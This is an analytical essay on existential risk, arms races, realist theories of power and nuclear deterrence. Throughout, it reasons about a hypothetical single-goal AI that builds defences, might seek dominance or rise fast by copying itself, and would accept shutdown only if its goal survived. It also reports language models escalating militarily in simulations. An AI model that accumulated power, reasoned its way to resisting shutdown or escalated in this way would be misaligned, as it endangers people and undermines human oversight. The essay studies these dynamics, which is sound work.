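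Philosophers and economists have debated the same calculation for humanity's survival. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something equally permanent, at one in six by 2100. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have a 16 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years and practically no chance of lasting ten thousand.

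People who believe in risks of this size and still hope for a long future usually think the danger is temporary. They think humanity is going through a "time of perils", after which the risk will be very low, an idea Trammell and Aschenbrenner trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Thorstad (2022) argued in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that the case for giving overwhelming importance to existential risk depends on this hypothesis, and that high estimates of the risk usually weaken the case.

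The simplest calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every century. At 20 per cent per century, humanity can expect to complete four more centuries on average, or five if this century's risk were removed entirely. At 1 per cent, removing this century's risk would raise the figure from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases because removing a higher risk does more to improve the chance of surviving this century, but the same high risk in later centuries means that a catastrophe can be expected sooner.

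If the risk instead falls from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent after this century, removing this century's risk raises the expected number of centuries survived from 800 to 1,000, a gain of 200. Nearly all of that gain depends on the assumption that the risk will fall, and Thorstad thought people had given poor reasons for believing it. Even the lower risk would rule out surviving forever, because it stays constant at 0.1 per cent per century, but a hundred thousand years would be enough for most purposes.

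*Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner 2020) gives an economic reason to expect the fall in risk. In its model, risk follows a Kuznets curve, rising as a society grows richer and later falling because people become wealthy enough to spend heavily on safety. But Aschenbrenner also found that catastrophe may be impossible to avert if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly yields less and less. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thought that the fall in risk came mainly from assuming that safety research cuts risk exponentially and does so fast enough, the same two assumptions that let the red-car AI become secure with little effort.

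According to Harris's *Summary* (2023), Thorstad objected that the model ties risk to consumption, when the worst risks come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their 2024 model, which replaced the earlier one, meets this objection. They start from the finite-sum condition, with an integral in place of the sum. Humanity has a chance of lasting only if the area under its hazard curve is finite, so a society that stopped developing while it still faced some hazard would be certain to perish eventually.

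In their main model, the level of technology, A, grows at a constant rate g and sets the most that people could consume. A planner chooses the fraction x that they actually consume and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard is

δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β

where δ̄ is a constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive, so that better technology is more dangerous if x stays the same. They also assume that β is greater than α, so that a society which held its consumption steady and put all further growth into safety would become safer. Finally, β is greater than 1, which gives safety diminishing returns. The planner cares about consumption, discounts the future and has no special concern for humanity's long-term survival.

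At first the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises, because people are poor enough that consumption is worth the danger. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so x eventually starts to fall. Whether the hazard then falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, the hazard eventually falls exponentially, and humanity has that chance. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls as 1/t, which is just too slow. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level and catastrophe is certain.

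Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with γ at 1.5, growth of 2 per cent a year and a current hazard of 0.1 per cent a year. In this example, the hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of never suffering a self-inflicted catastrophe. They took γ and the growth rate from the economic literature, but chose some of the other values partly to make a clear graph, so the 65 per cent is not a forecast.

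With these values, the fraction of potential output that the surviving civilisation consumes eventually halves about every 58 years. Consumption still grows by 0.8 per cent a year, but nearly all the remaining output goes to safety. Like the AI that has its one red car and no other use for its steel, people in the model come close to having enough of everything except security. This is why humanity survives in the model, and also why its demand for security never saturates.

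One difference is that much of the planner's sacrifice could consist of restraint. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count a ban on a dangerous production process as a safety measure, along with spending on measures such as pandemic detection. An AI that protected itself by avoiding dangerous activities would be far better for those around it than one that protected itself by building defences.

The model is less useful for predicting what people will do, because it assumes that the planner always chooses the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this, and mention that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that actual policy is far from optimal. They also cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, although they think a broader count would be much larger.

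Trammell and Aschenbrenner's more controversial conclusion is that faster growth usually makes humanity safer in the long run, because it shortens the dangerous period and brings forward the wealth that pays for safety. A commenter in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* replied that this probably fails if the risk peaks high enough, which the commenter thought might happen with advanced AI. The commenter suggested putting a larger share of resources into safety without changing the growth rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results are also less clear when the danger comes from introducing new technologies rather than from having them. In that case, complete stagnation is safest, and faster growth can raise or lower the total risk. The abstract of a newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), claims only that the growth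 rate with the least risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) criticised Thorstad but shared some of his pessimism. He wrote that new risks seem to be multiplying, and that tackling them one at a time won't be enough without "a real game-changer". The finite-sum condition supports this, because removing one danger lowers the hazard only once, and the condition requires it to keep falling.

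A commenter on an early draft, in the 2019 thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, raised a problem that greater wealth might not solve: fear of conquest can lead a society to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich it is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model has a single planner, who can trade consumption for safety without considering what others will do. If there are two planners and each sees the other's defences as a threat, more spending by both could leave the hazard unchanged or increase it.

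## How much strength is enough when rivals respond?

If a rival sees an agent's defences as a threat and responds, a given amount of defence no longer provides a fixed amount of safety. Suppose an agent with strength x has a chance x/(x + y) of surviving an attack by a rival with strength y. For a 90 per cent chance, it needs nine times the rival's strength. If the rival then grows by 3 per cent a year, the agent has to grow just as fast to keep that chance. It must be 19 times as strong as it was at the start after one century, and 2.6 million times as strong after five. By contrast, an agent guarding forever against a fixed danger on the exponential curve only had to double its spending between the thousandth period and the millionth.

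Two agents who each insist on 90 per cent security can't both have it, since each would need nine times the other's strength. Technology that favours defence can remove this conflict. If a unit of strength counts twenty times as much in defence as in attack, each agent needs only 0.45 times the other's strength, so both can be satisfied at once.

### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described what happens without such technology. States that want only to be safe acquire power to escape the power of others. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on" (quoted in Snyder 2002, *Mearsheimer's World*). Herz called this the security dilemma, and it can arise even when no state wants anything that belongs to another.

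Snyder points out that doing nothing is also dangerous, because a rival may take advantage of a state that fails to arm. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack, and when others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A locked garage around the red car threatens nobody, whereas a fleet of drones that can destroy every factory making blue paint threatens many people, even if the AI built it only to protect the car.

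### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker best known for his work on the mathematics of weather, began to write equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race gives the rate at which two sides change their levels of arms, x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The first side adds arms in proportion to the other side's arms (k), cuts back in proportion to its own (a, which Richardson called fatigue and expense), and adds a constant amount for its grievances (g). The second side does the same with l, b and h.

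Arms stop changing when both rates are zero, which happens at

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

and at a matching value of y. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* give the condition for the two sides to settle there, which is that ab must be greater than kl. In other words, fatigue has to outweigh reaction. If the two sides are equal, the condition is simply that a is greater than k, and each side settles at g/(a − k). With a and g both equal to 1, and both sides starting from nothing, the results are:

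| Reaction, k | Level at which arms settle | Time to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 |
| 1.1 | no limit | – |

When k is 0.9, nine tenths of each side's arms exist only because of the other side's arms. When k is 1.1, each side has 17 units of arms after 10 periods, 64 after 20 and almost 1,500 after 50. A small increase in how strongly the two sides react to each other can turn a modest demand for security into an unlimited one, even when neither side's grievances change.

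One calm side can make up for a nervous one, because the condition depends on the product of k and l. If the first side reacts with k = 2 and the second with l = 0.4, the first settles at 15 units and the second at 7. Good intentions are less reliable at preventing a race. Suppose both sides are content, so g and h are −1, but k and l are both 1.1. The balance point is then 10 units each. If both start with 9, they disarm completely, but if both start with 11, they race. Richardson thought much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness.

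The number of rivals also matters. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that three countries can be unstable together even though each pair would be stable alone. If k is 0.6, for example, two equal sides settle at 2.5 units each. But if three sides all fear one another, each reacts to two rivals, so the total reaction is 1.2 and their arms grow without limit. With eleven such agents, k would have to be below 0.1 for arms to settle. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) shows, for a more elaborate version of the model, that a long enough delay before each side responds can also make arms rise and fall in cycles instead of settling.

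### What the coefficients would mean for an AI

For an AI, k would be the rate at which it adds to its defences for each unit of strength it sees in a rival. Better defensive technology or good reasons to trust the rival would lower k. The constant g would cover everything the AI prepares for regardless of the rival's present strength, including hail and imagined enemies.

The meaning of a is less clear. Smith lists three readings: the exhaustion Richardson had in mind, the speed at which a side moves towards the level of arms it wants, and the inertia of a bureaucracy. The choice between the first two matters a lot for the red-car AI. If a is exhaustion, it depends on what the AI gives up by arming, which is close to nothing. If a is zero, so is ab, and the race has no limit, however quickly the AI's human rivals tire of it.

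If a is instead a speed, it could be high for an AI that builds quickly. The outcome then depends on the ratio k/a, which is the strength the AI wants for each unit its rival has, on top of what it keeps for other reasons. An AI with no other use for its steel might want nine times its rival's strength. The race then settles only if the rival is content with less than a ninth of the AI's strength.

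The lecture notes also describe a variant in which each side reacts only to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, so that ky becomes K(y − x). This version always settles if both sides have some fatigue, and it settles even if the rival has some and the AI has none. In that second case, with the other coefficients at 1, the rival stops at 2 units and the AI at 3, because the AI then has the fixed lead it wants. Richardson thought this variant did not describe nations adequately, since arms races do happen, but an AI that wanted only a fixed lead would be much easier to satisfy than one that wanted to be several times as strong as its rival.

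### How well the model fits

Richardson tested his equations on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted each year's increase against the level of spending, the four points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The slope gave a value for k − a of about 0.73 a year, well inside the unstable range. On that line, the yearly increase would be zero at a spending level of £195 million. Richardson thought goodwill between the alliances could have offset military spending up to that amount. Spending was £4 million above that level in 1909, and the excess more than doubled every year afterwards.

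The fit is impressive, but it rests on only four points, and Richardson had assumed for simplicity that the two alliances had the same coefficients. Arms industries inside each country could also produce exponential growth without any reaction to the other side. Smith notes that some critics think such internal causes explain arms races better than reactions do.

Smith concludes that later tests provide limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan fitted the model better than most rivals between 1962 and 1997, but the relation seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. The model is also vague enough that a researcher who tries enough measures of arms and time lags can probably find a version that fits. It is therefore more useful for showing what makes an arms race settle than for predicting the level it will settle at.

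Richardson wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A capable AI would presumably stop to think, and might see that its own arms were causing its rival to arm. The language models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) showed little sign of this when they played the leaders of simulated nations. Every model steadily built up its nation's military capacity in every scenario, even though it could have disarmed and would have gained political stability and influence by doing so. Those models are now old, and they may have been imitating the way people write about states.

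### How much power does a state need?

Realists in international relations, who explain what states do by power and the lack of any government above them, disagree about how much strength a state should aim for. Kenneth Waltz thought a state should want an "appropriate" amount of power, because too little may invite an attack and too much may lead other states to arm and join forces against it. On this view, a state that has balanced a dangerous opponent has no further need to grow.

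John Mearsheimer, who calls his position offensive realism, argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that no amount of strength is enough. States can't be sure of one another's intentions, they can't easily tell how much power they need, and what is enough today may not be enough later. A great power is therefore safest as a hegemon, the only great power in its system. Mearsheimer thought oceans make it almost impossible for an army to dominate the world, so a state has to settle for dominating its own region and trying to stop hegemons from arising elsewhere. Oceans are much less of an obstacle to software, so an AI might have no such regional stopping point.

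William Wohlforth argued that a very large lead can be stable, because weaker states have no hope of matching it and don't try. He was writing about the United States after the collapse of the Soviet Union.

Snyder calls Waltz's states "satisficers", which stop when they have enough, and Mearsheimer's "maximizers". In Snyder's account, states follow Baldwin's stopping rule, so Waltz can say that the returns to security fall until a state stops, well short of hegemony. Mearsheimer seems to believe the opposite, since he expects a state with a marked advantage to be more aggressive than one with strong opponents.

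The historical record doesn't settle the matter. Mearsheimer examined six great powers, and Snyder accepts that four of them, Japan, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union, mostly behaved as Mearsheimer predicted, at least until they met strong resistance. But Snyder says it would be hard to find a more aggressive group of states. He also objects that the theory can't be refuted if it treats every peaceful state as merely biding its time.

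Slenzok (2025) points out in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?* that four of the five bids for regional hegemony Mearsheimer discusses failed, usually with the destruction of the state that made them. Only the United States succeeded, and its neighbours were exceptionally weak. Trying to become a hegemon may therefore be foolish even if being one is good. Mearsheimer defends the failed attempts as calculated risks that came close to succeeding.

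### Fiammenghi's curve

Fiammenghi (2011) argues in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* that the three positions describe different parts of the same curve, which plots a state's probability of survival against its share of the system's military strength.

At first, more power makes a state safer, because it becomes harder to attack and more useful as an ally. Beyond a certain point, its allies begin to fear its control more than they fear their enemies, and some of them leave. Neutral states realise they may soon have no choice but to submit, and they join the other side. From here, each gain in power leaves the state less safe. But if it keeps growing and survives, it eventually becomes too strong for all the others to defeat together. They give up and side with it, and its security rises again.

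A state can become less secure as it grows stronger, as Germany did. In 1887 Germany was at the centre of a web of agreements that protected it. By 1908 it was much stronger but less secure, because France, Russia and Britain had drawn together.

Fiammenghi puts the top of the first rise, which he calls the security threshold, at about one third of the system's military capabilities. He takes this figure from a study by Jack Levy and William Thompson, who found that European land powers tended to provoke opposing coalitions at about that level. The second rise begins at what he calls the absolute security threshold. Logically this should be 50 per cent, but he lowers it to about 45 because alliances are hard to organise. Despite the name, this is still relative security, because growing rivals could push the leader back below the threshold. Both figures are tentative, and there is no particular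 reason to expect the same ones for AI agents. In a later study, Levy and Thompson found that naval powers seldom provoked such coalitions, which suggests that the kind of strength matters as well as the amount.

A state that cares only about security might stop at either of two points on the curve. It can stay near one third and avoid alarming anyone, as Britain did for much of the nineteenth century, or it can try to get past 45 per cent. Fiammenghi regards both as rational. Staying near one third has low costs and leaves the state free to join coalitions against others, but the position is "always precarious", because new powers can rise and old ones recover.

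Whether an agent is safer staying at the first threshold or moving to the second can depend on how long it wants to be safe. Suppose an agent at the first threshold has a 2 per cent chance of destruction in each decade. Crossing to the second takes one decade and carries a 20 per cent chance of destruction, after which the chance falls to 0.1 per cent per decade.

| Period the agent cares about | Chance of survival if it stays | Chance of survival if it crosses |
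|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 90% | 80% |
| 100 years | 82% | 79% |
| 1,000 years | 13% | 72% |

With these numbers, crossing is the better choice if the AI has to keep its car red for more than about 116 years. An AI that has to guard its car for fifty years would stay where it is, but one that wants the car red for a thousand years would take the risk.

A state can try to make the crossing safer by hiding its aims, by winning others over with an ideology or by paying them not to resist. Payments may not work for long, because a state past the second threshold has little need to continue them, and rivals who foresee this have a reason to oppose it while they still can. Speed may be more effective, since Fiammenghi allows that a power could rise too fast for others to organise. This possibility seems more serious with software that can copy itself than with a state that has to train soldiers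 and build ships.

The dip in the middle isn't inevitable. Fiammenghi says he would draw a flat line for European states today, because they form a community in which one state's growth no longer alarms its neighbours.

### Does survival come before everything else?

Slenzok's main objection is that Mearsheimer's assumptions don't lead to a constant search for hegemony unless one also assumes that states will sacrifice any other aim for survival. Like Wolfers, he expects governments to weigh security against everything else they want. A state as secure as Turkey, in his example, may reasonably decide that it has better uses for its money than a bid for hegemony.

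He makes the same point about uncertainty. Mearsheimer is right that no state can be sure of another's intentions, but people live with uncertainty in every other part of life. Canadians can't be certain that the United States won't invade, yet they don't organise their country around that possibility. A state that is unsure of others' intentions has to assume the worst only if it treats even a small risk to its survival as intolerable.

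It is also unclear whose survival is at stake. Leaders often survive the wars they lose, and voters have little reason to study foreign policy when a single vote is unlikely to change the outcome. Slenzok expects policy to serve the interests of whoever has influence, usually with the next election in mind.

Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato replied to an earlier form of this criticism in *How States Think* (2023). They argue that a firm exists to make money and may be happy to merge with a larger one, but people rely on their political communities for protection, and these "exist in order to exist". Survival comes first, in their view, because nothing else is possible without it. Slenzok answers that people can't put both their own survival and their community's above everything else, since communities sometimes ask their members to die for them. His argument seems stronger, because something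 can be necessary for all of a person's other aims without being worth every sacrifice, as he says of health.

Fiammenghi's curve suggests a stronger reply. Slenzok relies on each added unit of security being worth less than the last, but an added unit of power may bring as much security as the last, or more. A state just short of the second threshold could become much more secure with a little more strength, and might seek it even if it valued survival no more than its neighbours do. Slenzok comes close to this point when he says that Mearsheimer would have to treat hegemony as a single indivisible unit. He rejects that idea because leaders obviously care about smaller differences too. They do, but this doesn't show that the last step isn't worth taking. However, the reply only helps states that are already near the threshold, and few ever are.

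### An AI with one goal

Slenzok concedes that some actor could value security as highly as Mearsheimer's theory requires, but thinks it absurd to expect this of most governments. The red-car AI comes much closer to valuing security that highly, because it has no competing wants, no lobbies to satisfy and no election to win. It doesn't need Mearsheimer's rule about assuming the worst, because when it gives up nothing by defending itself, the slightest chance that its neighbours are hostile is reason enough to arm, unless arming makes them more hostile.

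In one respect, the AI fits the assumption worse than a state does, because it values its own survival only as a means to its goal. Mearsheimer and Rosato's states can't accept a merger, but the AI could accept one, or even let somebody switch it off, if it were confident that the new owner would keep the car red. An AI whose only goal was its own continued existence would not have these options.

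Putting security first doesn't make a bid for hegemony sensible either, because the AI could lose its car if the bid failed. On the falling part of Fiammenghi's curve, more strength makes the AI less safe, so it has a reason to stop at the first threshold even if steel is free. The other agents' reaction then limits how much strength the AI seeks, as opportunity cost does for a state. But this works only while they can still combine against the AI, and only if the AI doesn't expect to become too strong for them to stop.

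## Have nuclear powers found a point at which they had enough weapons?

Nuclear weapons can make a state safe without making it stronger than its rivals. If it could still destroy an attacker's main cities after the worst possible attack, it matters much less which of them has more bombs. Minimum deterrence, also called finite deterrence, is the policy of keeping only enough nuclear weapons to do an attacker more harm than it could gain by attacking. A state that follows this policy should at some point want no more weapons, even if its rival keeps building them.

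Such a state needs a force that can survive a first strike and then hit back. Suppose it holds N warheads, a share s of them survives the strike, and a share p of the survivors reaches the target. The number it delivers is

D = N·s·p

To deliver 200 warheads, it has to hold 200/(s·p):

| Share surviving, s | Share getting through, p | Warheads needed, N |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 247 |
| 50% | 80% | 500 |
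| 10% | 80% | 2,500 |
| 10% | 40% | 5,000 |

The rival can change this result only by lowering s or p. If nobody can find a state's submarines, the rival can't destroy them by building more missiles, so the state has something close to absolute security. But the rival knows where the state's silos are and can aim each extra warhead at a silo.

In a 1966 paper, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, Robert McNamara, then the American defence secretary, compared the cost of missile payload with the cost of payload that would still work after a Soviet attack. Over ten years, a thousand pounds of payload cost $4.5 million on a Minuteman missile in a silo and $14.2 million on a Polaris missile in a submarine. Each thousand pounds that still worked after a heavy attack would have cost $62 million on Minuteman and $31.8 million on Polaris. The Polaris figure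 was the same for a light attack. The Minuteman costs imply that about 90 per cent of the ready missiles would survive a light attack, but only 10 per cent would survive a heavy one.

### McNamara's ceiling

William Kaufmann, who advised McNamara, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* that McNamara kept asking him what the ceiling on nuclear forces was. They settled on "assured destruction", which McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967) defined as a reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, even after absorbing a surprise first strike. The Pentagon took unacceptable damage to mean the loss of 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

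Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, described its damage estimates in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the book gives these figures for retaliation with one-megaton warheads:

| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
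| Gain from doubling | 6 points | 13 points |

About 200 delivered warheads therefore met the criterion. If damage had followed an exponential curve, the second hundred would have added 13 percentage points to the share of the population killed and 24 to the share of industry destroyed. The estimated increases were about half as large, presumably because planners aim the first warheads at the biggest cities. Enthoven and Smith reported that larger attacks brought sharply diminishing returns compared with their expense.

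McNamara let cost limit US forces only beyond the threshold for deterrence. In the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), he wrote that the country must have enough destructive power to deter an attack "regardless of the costs or the difficulties involved". This put survival above everything else, as Mearsheimer expects states to do. For "damage limiting", meaning measures to protect Americans if deterrence failed, he followed Baldwin's stopping rule and weighed the cost against the diminishing returns.

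The threshold was less exact than it looks, because planners could estimate how many people a bomb would kill, but nobody had measured how many deaths it takes to deter a government. In a December 1964 memorandum held by the National Security Archive, McNamara suggested a threshold of 55 million Soviet deaths and the loss of more than two thirds of industry. In his 1967 speech, he said it would take 400 weapons to destroy half of Soviet industry and kill a third of the population, although 100 were enough to destroy more than half of industry according to the Systems Analysis estimates. According to a critique from Brookings (2012), such calculations only appear to answer the question of how much is enough with mathematical precision.

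Using a fixed amount of damage as the threshold is also a problem, because the damage needed to deter a rival depends partly on how much that rival fears an attack. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, written before the 1960s arms build-up, pointed out that Soviet leaders might sometimes think waiting was more dangerous than attacking. If they saw a 50 per cent chance that the United States was about to strike first and kill 100 million people, their expected loss from waiting would be 50 million lives, so a threat to kill 10 million in retaliation might not stop them.

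### What the nuclear powers built

Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* lists several early official estimates that were quite small. In 1957 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, thought 232 warheads could destroy the Soviet Union. Fifteen Polaris submarines, with 16 single-warhead missiles each, could have carried that many, but he wanted 45 submarines with 29 always at sea. Those 29 would have carried 464 warheads, so enough would remain even if half were lost or failed. In 1960 General Maxwell Taylor thought "a few hundred" missiles would be enough. Burke's navy stood to gain from a policy based on submarines, which may have influenced his view.

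The United States built far more. By 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 656 missile launchers on 41 submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. McNamara said in his speech that the forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons, over five times the 400 he considered sufficient. The total American stockpile, including short-range weapons, peaked in 1967 at about 31,000 warheads. The Soviet stockpile later reached roughly 40,000, and the world total peaked in the mid-1980s at more than 70,000, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*.

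Britain and France stopped at a few hundred warheads each, but they also had the United States as an ally, so it's hard to tell whether those warheads were enough on their own. China is better evidence for minimum deterrence, because it kept a small force even while it had hostile relations with both superpowers during part of the Cold War. Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, that China could have put several warheads on each missile from the early 1980s but didn't do so until 2014.

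None of these states suffered a nuclear attack. This shows that a government can survive for decades with a small arsenal, but not that the arsenal kept it safe, since perhaps nobody intended to attack.

### Why the superpowers went further

Some of the excess came from the choice of targets. In *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15* (1961), General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the Chiefs wanted the United States to emerge from the first nuclear exchange with enough power left to impose its will on the enemy. This would require destroying Soviet weapons, a strategy called counterforce, as well as cities. In his 1966 paper, McNamara expected the Soviet Union to increase its intercontinental missile launchers from at most 364 that year to as many as 1,000 in 1971. A planner who wanted two warheads for each launcher would need up to 728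 in 1966 and up to 2,000 in 1971, while the number needed to target cities would hardly change.

McNamara doubted that counterforce could succeed against the Soviet Union. According to the National Security Archive, he told President Kennedy in 1962 that he had rejected Air Force proposals for a first-strike capability because about 100 Soviet missiles would survive. If each delivered one warhead, the damage would still be enormous.

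Other officials wanted a standard that compared the two sides. Harold Brown, then Secretary of the Air Force, proposed in *Memorandum From the Secretary of the Air Force (Brown)* that Soviet losses in a nuclear war should be at least as severe as American ones, and that the surviving military balance should not favour the Soviet Union. If both sides had adopted the first part, only equal losses could have satisfied them both. Brown later became defence secretary, and in 1990 he argued that 1,000 American warheads would be "a very stable deterrent".

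Domestic politics had the same effect. In a WGBH interview, *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled that the Air Force had misread intelligence about Soviet missiles in good faith, and that the United States had been ahead. When he contradicted the story of a "missile gap", critics demanded that he and Kennedy resign. Later, the Joint Chiefs cited a Soviet defensive system called Tallinn as a reason to build an American missile defence. Analysts eventually concluded that Tallinn was weak, according to the Office of the Historian.

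The armed services also asked for more than they received. They proposed spending $50.5 billion on strategic forces over the five years from 1967, but McNamara recommended $27.3 billion. If nobody had refused them, they might have exceeded the assured-destruction threshold by much more.

Insurance against future Soviet technology is probably the best explanation for the excess McNamara himself supported. He wanted forces able to cope with a "worst plausible case". In 1965 he worried that the Soviet Union might deploy a good missile defence together with accurate multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads to different targets. He thought this unlikely, but in 1966 he recommended putting new Poseidon missiles with MIRVs on 31 submarines, at a cost of $3.2 billion over five years. He also wanted MIRVs on 400 Minuteman missiles.

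A state that becomes more pessimistic about s and p can want ten times as many weapons for the same goal, 5,000 instead of 500 in the table above.

McNamara had some reason to be cautious. In the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), he told President Johnson that the Soviet Union was deploying missiles in hardened silos faster than the previous year's intelligence forecast. But the pace did not exceed the "higher than expected" case on which the American programme was based. McNamara also declined to pay for protection against more extreme threats because he considered them too unlikely.

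But weapons that one side built as insurance could look like an attack force to the other. McNamara tried to judge the Soviet position "with extreme conservatism, as a Soviet planner might do". He found that after an American first strike, a Soviet missile force with the MIRVs he feared might kill less than 10 per cent of Americans. By his own standard for deterrence, too few Soviet missiles would have survived, so the Soviet Union would have had good reason to build more. Such reasoning can produce the strong reactions to a rival's arms that make Richardson's model unstable.

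MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets, made the problem worse. Suppose two equal sides keep all their missiles in silos, an attacking warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying a silo, and 80 per cent of the surviving warheads get through. If each missile carries one warhead, each side needs about 833 warheads to deliver 200 after an attack by the other. If each missile carries three, an attacker can send three warheads to every silo, and only 2.7 per cent of the missiles survive. Each side then needs about 9,300 warheads. Two states that want only to be able to retaliate can therefore end up with thousands of weapons if they keep them somewhere vulnerable. Submarines avoid this problem as long as they remain hard to find.

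### Can a small force stay hidden?

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that more accurate weapons and better sensors make it easier to find and destroy forces that used to be safe. In the example with one warhead on each missile, raising an attacker's chance of destroying a silo from 70 to 90 per cent raises the number of missiles each side needs from 833 to 2,500. Better sensors also threaten submarines and mobile launchers, which lose most of the advantage of moving if an enemy can locate them.

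Small arsenals are more vulnerable than large ones to counterforce, meaning strikes on an enemy's nuclear weapons. A study by the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation that tracks nuclear forces, called counterforce essentially hopeless when Russia had thousands of weapons but "not quite so hopeless" against much smaller arsenals. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each hidden launcher has a 36 per cent chance of destroying all of 20 launchers, but only a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying all of 100. A state with 20 may therefore want more, even if it has no interest in matching its rival. These figures assume that the attacker's successes are independent. If one new sensor could find every submarine at once, adding 80 launchers of the same kind would help much less.

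The attacker still has to be very confident before it strikes, because a single surviving submarine might destroy several cities. The target can also respond with decoys, quieter submarines or more launchers. Lieber and Press argue convincingly that keeping an arsenal survivable takes constant work, but their case is weaker if they mean that a first strike has become attractive.

Missile defence raises the requirement by lowering p. If the share of warheads that get through falls from 80 to 40 per cent, a state facing that defence needs twice as many warheads. In a 1966 paper, McNamara considered a limited defence of 25 American cities, with an investment cost of $10.3 billion, and a heavier defence of 52, at $19.8 billion. He thought the Soviet Union would almost surely respond by expanding its offensive forces. It could restore its ability to retaliate against the limited defence for about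 $10 billion over ten years, and against the heavier one for about $20 billion. Both governments could spend the money and end up roughly as vulnerable as before. McNamara rejected both deployments in that paper.

Kristensen and Korda think this competition still drives much of today's modernisation. They say perhaps the most important cause is that every nuclear power wants to keep a secure second-strike force even as its adversaries' weapons and defences improve. A state can therefore have enough warheads and still have to keep spending on deterrence indefinitely.

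### The arsenals in 2026

At the beginning of 2026, nine states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use. The estimates below come from Kristensen and Korda, except that the American figure is the total minus the other eight, and the British one assumes a stockpile at the old official limit.

| State | Warheads in military stockpile, January 2026 | Recent direction |
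|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 | slight rise, partly a revised estimate |
| United States | about 3,700 | roughly stable |
| China | about 620 | growing |
| France | about 290 | stable, with plans to grow |
| Britain | about 225 | stable, with a higher limit of 260 |
| India | about 190 | growing slightly |
| Pakistan | about 170 | stable |
| Israel | about 90 | stable |
| North Korea | about 60 | growing |

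The world total of nuclear warheads is far below its peak, but it is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). SIPRI estimates that 4,012 warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases, while Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), writing for the FAS, estimate 3,912.

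China's expansion is the strongest evidence against the idea that it had found a natural limit. The US Department of Defense assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. Kristensen and Korda think China, which has long stored its warheads separately, may also have begun to keep up to 34 of them with its operational forces. They see this, along with the early-warning system China is developing, as an attempt to strengthen its ability to retaliate.

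That explanation fits minimum deterrence, since better American sensors and missile defences would increase the number of warheads China needs. But China may also want more influence over its neighbours, which a larger arsenal would help it gain. China has kept some of its restraint so far. It doesn't seem to have put MIRVs on the missiles in the new silo fields. SIPRI estimates that even if China exceeds 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States has now (Defence Industry Europe, *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*).

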